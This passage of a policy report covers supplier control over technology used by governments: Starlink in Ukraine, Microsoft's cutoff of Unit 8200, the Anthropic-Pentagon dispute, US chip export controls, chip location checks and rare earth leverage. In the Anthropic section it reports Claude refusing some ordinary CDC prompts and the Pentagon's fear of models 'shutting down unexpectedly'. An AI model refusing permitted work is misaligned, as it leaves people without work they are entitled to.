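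In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was trying to retake territory. At least a hundred terminals lost service, drones lost their connection, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position as planned. One of the sources said Musk feared Ukrainian advances might provoke a nuclear response. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong, so this episode is less certain than the refusal over Crimea.

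In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. The company's terms say that the service is not designed for weapons. But Ukraine had already been using Starlink in the war for a year with the company's knowledge, and those terms did not show where the service would stop working.

Ukraine never found a full replacement for Starlink. In April 2025 the French company Eutelsat, which runs the rival OneWeb satellites, had fewer than a thousand terminals there, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. OneWeb had about 650 satellites and Starlink more than 7,000. The Pentagon reduced Musk's personal control by signing a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also began selling a military version, Starshield, whose government customers could decide how to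 use it. These changes shifted some of Ukraine's dependence from Musk to the US government. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals, which Musk denied.

The same control later helped Ukraine. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through unofficial channels, and in February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in the country to registered terminals. Many Russian units lost their connection within days.

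### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system could collect the calls of much of the population of Gaza and the West Bank, and the unit kept a large part of the recordings in a data centre in the Netherlands.

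Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September Smith told employees that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft based the decision on its standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

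The seven weeks gave the unit time to prepare. According to the Guardian's sources, it moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision made the surveillance less convenient and perhaps more expensive, but there is no good evidence that the decision ended it.

Microsoft had also missed the problem in a review published in May, which found no evidence that the Israeli military was using Azure to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said that in the later investigation it relied on its own business records and did not look at the unit's content, out of respect for customers' privacy. Being technically able to see a customer's data does little to help a cloud company catch abuse if its privacy commitments, for good reasons, keep it from looking. In this case, Microsoft depended on journalists and their sources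 to learn what its customer was doing.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available on the American military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human decision.

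Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. The Pentagon had worked under both limits without treating them as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

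On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

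Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the military and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so if the government had enforced this literally, Anthropic would have lost its main suppliers of compute as well as a customer. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded it from supplying military national security systems.

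Among civilian agencies, the federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days to remove it.

#### What the label means

Hegseth labelled an American company a supply chain risk over the terms of a contract, using two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive purchases. One of them, passed after Congress became worried in 2010 about attacks through imported technology, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

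A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander can't reasonably wait to reach a company by phone.

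The court found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written limits on Claude's use.

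A model could still refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military's version had fewer restrictions, and testing before use should find most such refusals, though probably not all.

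#### How long replacement took

OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but replacing Claude took much longer. The Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, on 1 May (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). As of 11 September, the Pentagon was preparing to move its last classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Qué! reported on 20 October that the military had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline (*El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026).

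The US military is the world's richest and had several willing suppliers, but it needed more than seven months to replace a single AI model. Meanwhile, it kept using a product it had officially called a security risk. Anthropic could have made the switch harder, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newer models. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by April, according to news reports cited in the court's order. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration still divided over the company in September.

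#### The June directive

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive for the military and intelligence agencies. It requires them to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that, without the government's approval, no company can disable, materially change or prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the directive's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and urgent operations.

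It is unclear how far the memorandum reaches. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, reads it as ordering agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Breaking Defense reads it the same way and notes that the National Security Agency reportedly already had an exception. But the text refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. A lawyer could argue that a written restriction alone is not such a capability, or that the threat of suing over the restriction is one.

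The directive is also milder than Hegseth's position in some respects. According to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), it does not order agencies to label such companies supply chain risks or make them adopt the "all lawful uses" standard. It also tells agencies to work with more than one AI provider, which would reduce their dependence on any one company, whatever terms it set.

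#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two labels in different courts. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the one issued under the older law, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the evidence did not justify such wide penalties. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

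On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The court had also deferred to the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the label during the case because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

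These rulings can both stand for now because they concern different laws, and the Washington court does not hear appeals from California. Together they exclude Anthropic from the military purchases covered by the surviving label, but leave it free to work with other agencies and with contractors on unrelated business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

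### When a supplier overrules an elected government

A supplier's power to refuse service can protect people a government is mistreating. Most Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded could not vote in Israeli elections and had little hope of stopping the surveillance in court, so Microsoft's terms were one of the few restraints on it. But the same power let Musk limit the operations of an elected government that was defending its own territory, and Ukrainian voters had no way to hold him to account.

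The case against supplier limits is strongest when lives depend on the service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not the head of an AI company. A company may also be wrong about what is safe, and it usually knows less than the military about a particular operation.

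At the appeals court in May, Anthropic's lawyer answered a similar argument by saying that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This answer is persuasive where another supplier is ready, but Ukraine had none in 2022 and the Pentagon needed months to bring in others. It would also fail if every capable company set the same limit. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes how OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. If all the leading labs did this, a few companies would in effect be making military policy. Congress could settle the matter more legitimately by deciding which uses of AI in surveillance and weapons are lawful.

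A written limit that the customer knows about in advance is much easier to defend than a decision made during a battle. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two limits from the start and could plan around them. Ukrainian soldiers near Kherson, if the Reuters account is right, learned of Musk's limit when they lost service. Microsoft had also published its rule against mass surveillance, but enforced it only after journalists exposed the violation.

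Written limits are also weaker when a supplier cannot see how a customer uses its product, because it has to trust the customer to obey them. The military's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. This lack of access protects military secrets and prevents the company from shutting Claude down remotely. It also means Anthropic would learn of dangerous behavior by Claude on a classified network only if the Pentagon reported it.

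## American chips, Chinese rare earths and the dispute over controls built into hardware

American companies design the best AI chips. China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, 17 metals, some of which are used in the strongest magnets. Each country has used its position against the other. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips can be sold to Chinese buyers, and in 2025 China restricted rare earth exports so widely that some factories abroad stopped work. A truce has suspended part of these measures until 10 January 2027.

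AI chips may also be able to prove where they are. That could help enforce export controls, or one day an agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese government suspects that such a feature would let the United States switch the chips off.

### From the first chip controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, stopped sales to China of chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so slow links waste much of the chips' speed. Nvidia slowed the links on its two best chips and kept selling them to China as the A800 and the H800.

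A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this route by limiting computing performance, whatever the speed of the links. BIS measures it as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but plenty of fast memory, which made it better at running finished models than at training new ones.

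BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also restricted that kind of memory when sold separately. China responded within a day of the announcement by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons.

| Date | American decision | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
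| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both fast computing and fast links | They could buy the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits on computing performance alone | They could buy the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July and August 2025 | Licences for the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue | Sales became legal again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | They could apply for a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20 |
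| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | They may lose chips they rent abroad |

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a loss of $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant the licences. Neither decision had much to do with any change in the chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also told Reuters that the government had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets". By that account, the United States gave up part of a security control to get rare earths.

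President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. Under the new policy, it would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if the exporter met several conditions.

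One condition is that the exporter of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 may send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States. These exports must not delay American customers' orders. The Chinese buyer has to check who uses the chips, and the exporter has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence allows. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This meant the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff, which is easier to defend in court than a share of export sales because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also gave Chinese buyers a new worry, because the laboratory stop would be a good opportunity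 to tamper with a chip.

BIS excludes military buyers but otherwise does not distinguish between how buyers plan to use the chips. A Chinese university that wanted H200s to test models for dangerous behaviour would face the same checks as a company that wanted them to train a competitor to Claude.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Export controls cover shipments, but Chinese companies can use chips that are outside China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Singapore's Megaspeed International provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to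 run Megaspeed.

The government had been tightening the rules on such arrangements for months. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operates. Foreign companies could still buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" compute is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s. BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one,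 so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips across several buildings. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one, which will probably make the region more dependent on American clouds.

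Morrison Foerster's account suggests that the threshold applies to the total a data centre provides to all such companies, not to each customer separately. A small Chinese company that rents 20 chips for safety tests would be far below it. But if the same data centre also serves a large Chinese developer, the operator may find it simplest to drop all its Chinese customers, including the company running safety tests.

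In the same document, BIS formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to license advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and for 18 months companies did not know what would replace it.

### China's answer: suspicion and Huawei

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip and supply documents. Washington had promised about two weeks earlier to allow the chip again. The regulator noted that American lawmakers were calling for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

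Over the next few months Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, told some of the largest to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, and banned foreign AI chips from data centres that received state money. By October, according to Huang, Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

Beijing also hesitated over the H200. In January 2026, as the American rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to keep the chip out. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. In late February, Nvidia said it had received some American licences but had not yet earned revenue from them, and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

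These decisions fit a policy of buying only as many American chips as China needs. If the Chinese government were certain that Nvidia's chips contained a switch, it would have little reason to approve any of them. It may accept the risk for a shopping site but not for a state data centre. The security warnings also helped Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, because customers who could not buy from Nvidia had to turn to domestic suppliers.

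In September 2025, Huawei published a plan to release new Ascend chips each year until 2028. It makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it could outperform Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent while using about four times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei is limited more by how many chips it can make.

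Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would have about 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes, down from 5% in 2025, and that the share would fall to 2% in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and his estimate leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, chips that China already has, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A 2025 survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues counted known AI supercomputers that were already running and found a narrower gap between the two countries, with about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China.

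By any measure, China could not replace American chips quickly. A cut-off would still do its harm slowly, because it would stop new deliveries but leave the chips already in Chinese data centres working. The harm would come much faster if the supplier could also turn those chips off.

### How a chip can prove where it is

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed verifying a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. This method doesn't need a satellite receiver, which would work badly indoors and be easy to fool with a false signal.

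1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key. If they match, the answer came from that chip, and the chip can only have produced it after the challenge arrived.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be from the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer.

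Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip between the server and the chip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

Someone who wants to hide the chip's location can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but they cannot make it seem nearer, because the answer would have to arrive sooner than a signal could travel the distance. The check can therefore prove that a chip is close to where it should be much more reliably than it can prove that the chip has gone somewhere else.

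Suppose that an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia and checks their location by timing their replies to a server in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to travel through fibre to a chip in Shenzhen and back. A reply in 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen, but a reply in 40 milliseconds could come from a smuggled chip or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. In that case, the exporter would have to repeat the check, try other servers or send someone to look.

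The 1,000 km limit also assumes that the signal uses fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, and financial traders already use chains of radio towers to send orders faster than fibre can. A smuggler with such a link could make the fibre calculation underestimate a chip's distance. A cautious inspector would use the higher speed and conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

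The maximum distance allowed between server and chip also has to depend on how close the border is. The area within 1,000 km of Hanoi includes much of southern China, so a server there would have to reject any reply that took longer than about a millisecond, which would limit it to chips within about 100 km. Operators would need trusted servers near every large group of chips, and someone would have to protect them.

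#### Who holds the keys

Nvidia gives each of its recent data-centre chips a unique private key during manufacture and certifies the matching public key, so that a customer can confirm that the chip is genuine. This check is only as trustworthy as the private key. Nvidia also signs the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, and the chip is designed to reject firmware without that signature. Nvidia therefore decides what official firmware can do, even on a chip in a Chinese owner's building.

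Anyone who copied a key out of a chip could defeat the check. They could put the copy in an ordinary computer next to the server and have that computer answer while the real chip worked in another country. Extracting a key from a modern chip is difficult and may destroy the chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a state could afford to lose some while learning how. A flaw in the firmware might also make the chip sign on someone else's behalf, and a dishonest server operator could report the wrong time.

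Owners can evade the check in less technical ways. They can move the chip after it passes, since a successful answer shows only where the chip was at that moment. They can also disconnect the chip from outside networks and say that security requires it, which is often true. The check would then show that the chip was missing, but not why.

A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia could have passed every location check while renting computing power to Chinese companies. The American rule of November instead relies on operators to check their customers.

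### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require a way of detecting smuggled AI chips. They have good reason to think current methods miss a lot. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report.

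*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose electronic location checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could borrow chips for the day of the visit. A location check would make this harder, because each chip would have to respond with its own key.

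The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. But Foster's account is easy to believe, because Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from network delays.

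Supporters hoped to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills senators were considering adding. Rehman expected the final text in December.

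### A safety check or a remote switch

If states ever agreed to limit dangerous AI training, inspectors would need to know where large groups of chips were, and chips that can prove their location could help inspectors find them. To do this, a chip must contain a key its owner cannot read, run firmware its owner cannot change, and answer messages from outside. A buyer who distrusts the supplier sees features that could also be used to switch the chip off remotely.

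Checking a chip's location does not require the ability to disable it. The technology companies GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would bring faster export approvals, more sales and access to new markets. The companies, which develop this kind of technology, acknowledged that they would benefit. Their argument is plausible, since a government that can see where chips have gone may allow more exports. It is strongest for buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, whom Washington would like to supply but does not fully trust. It applies less to buyers in China, because American controls are meant to limit the country's computing power wherever the chips are.

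Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against built-in controls in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He said that any hacker who found a hidden way to disable a chip could use it too, and that hospitals and other essential services depend on these chips. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American government scheme that would have given officials a way to decrypt private phone calls. A researcher soon found serious flaws in it. Reber accepted software that customers choose to install, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

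That distinction is useful, but it would not help much against smuggling, because a smuggler will not choose to install tracking software. A check that works on unwilling owners has to be compulsory, and Nvidia clearly has a commercial reason to oppose one, since Chinese customers who believe its chips contain a kill switch might buy from Huawei instead.

Beijing has published no evidence that the H20 contains a backdoor, and its wish to promote Huawei is a reason to treat the accusation with caution. Fear of American tampering is still reasonable. American intelligence secretly rigged Crypto AG's cipher machines for decades, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The order against Fable 5 also showed that the American government can make a company cut off every foreign user within hours. If Nvidia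 can sign new firmware, the government could try to order it to sign a version that shuts chips down.

An owner could refuse to install such an update. This protection disappears if the chip must regularly contact an outside server to keep working. Some supporters of hardware controls have proposed this, in the form of a licence that expires unless the supplier renews it. It is therefore more useful to argue about whether a missed check affects how the chip works than about whether the chip can report its location. A missed check that only alerts an inspector tells the supplier something about the owner, but one that stops the chip also lets the supplier disable the owner's work, including its safety work.

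A rival will not trust a supplier's promise not to add the second function later as long as the supplier alone controls the firmware. The dispute has already made the design harder to use for safety. American politicians presented location checks as a way to keep chips from China, so Chinese officials first saw them as a hostile measure. They would probably be suspicious of the same mechanism in an AI agreement, even one that both sides had helped to write.

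### How rare earths entered the dispute

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Two days later China responded with its own tariffs and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within a week or so American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%.

The licensing requirement caused harm faster than the chip controls had. A carmaker may keep only a few weeks' stock of magnets, and each car needs dozens of them for its motors and sensors. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of them. The requirement covered exports to every country, so it also disrupted European, Japanese and Indian manufacturers outside the dispute.

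On 12 May, negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut the tariffs for 90 days, but the Americans complained that rare earths were still arriving too slowly. At the end of the month, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Talks in London in June produced a deal in which China would speed up its rare earth export licences and the United States would lift the new restrictions. A few weeks later, Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 chip to China again.

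The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September BIS announced the affiliates rule, which would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. The rule would have immediately covered thousands more Chinese companies. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China planned to review applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips.

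The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. China had copied the method and used it against America's strongest industry. Strict enforcement could have slowed production of the AI chips that Washington was refusing to sell to China. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

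### The truce and its extension

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to ease some trade restrictions for a year. China suspended the October controls and, separately, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, as set out in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

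The truce left China's April licensing system in place for the first seven elements, which include dysprosium and terbium, two metals that help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Exporters still need permission for each sale. Chinese officials could therefore slow deliveries to a particular industry without breaking the truce, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from ordinary bureaucracy.

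As the suspension neared its end, Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that the suspended controls would return automatically and could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that these meetings led to a Board of Trade, a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

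On 9 November, a day before the October controls were due to return, China's commerce ministry confirmed that it would suspend them for two more months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no other details and that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting deal. The American suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end the same day, and the longer truce presumably covers it too.

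A week later Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an export control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the trade talks with China, so the people who wrote the rule were well placed to know what might end the truce. They apparently judged that Beijing would tolerate the rule.

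So far it has. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, and both spoke warmly of their relationship. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported on the 24th that China had then extended its other suspension, of restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States. That suspension was due to end on 27 November and now runs until 27 January 2027. The two leaders left the main disputes over AI chips unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade.

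### Restraint, or time to rearm

Mutual dependence has restrained both governments to some extent. Each had a severe measure ready in October 2025, and neither has used it since. The restraint also seems to have affected law enforcement. In November 2026, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments instead said that Commerce had been investigating since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If Trump's explanation is right, China's control of rare earths weakened the enforcement of American chip controls even without a request from Beijing.

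This kind of restraint is not obviously good for safety. People who think the chip controls slow dangerous AI development would count delaying them as a loss, but the delay may please those who think the controls mainly push China to build its own chips, which American inspectors will never be able to check.

Both governments are also using the time to reduce their dependence on each other, which suggests that neither expects the present exchange to last. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and agreed to buy the magnets from a new factory due to open in 2028. China is keeping foreign chips out of state data centres and paying for Huawei's growth.

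America and China will probably not finish replacing each other's supplies at the same time. America could have enough magnets for its most urgent military needs within a few years, but replacing China's refineries for everyone else would take much longer. If McGuire's forecast is right, Huawei will be further behind Nvidia in 2027 than it is now. Beijing would then have a reason to press for concessions while its hold on rare earths is still strong, a situation that Copeland's theory of trade expectations treats as dangerous. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) cites analysts who think this is already working in Xi's favour and that Trump has gained little from the year's three summits.

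The evidence suggests a pause rather than settled restraint. A government that trusted the arrangement would be unlikely to renew it for only two months at a time. The extension also expires on 10 January, more than five weeks before foreign data centres must have American licences to keep serving large Chinese customers. Beijing could therefore trade rare earths for access to the chips in those data centres before the licensing rule takes full effect.

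## Chinese open models in Western products and safety research

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and many American companies and AI safety researchers use them. Once someone downloads a model to their own computers, its developer cannot switch it off or see how it is used. The user still depends on the developer for the next version and has to accept training that no outsider has inspected.

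### How widely American companies use them

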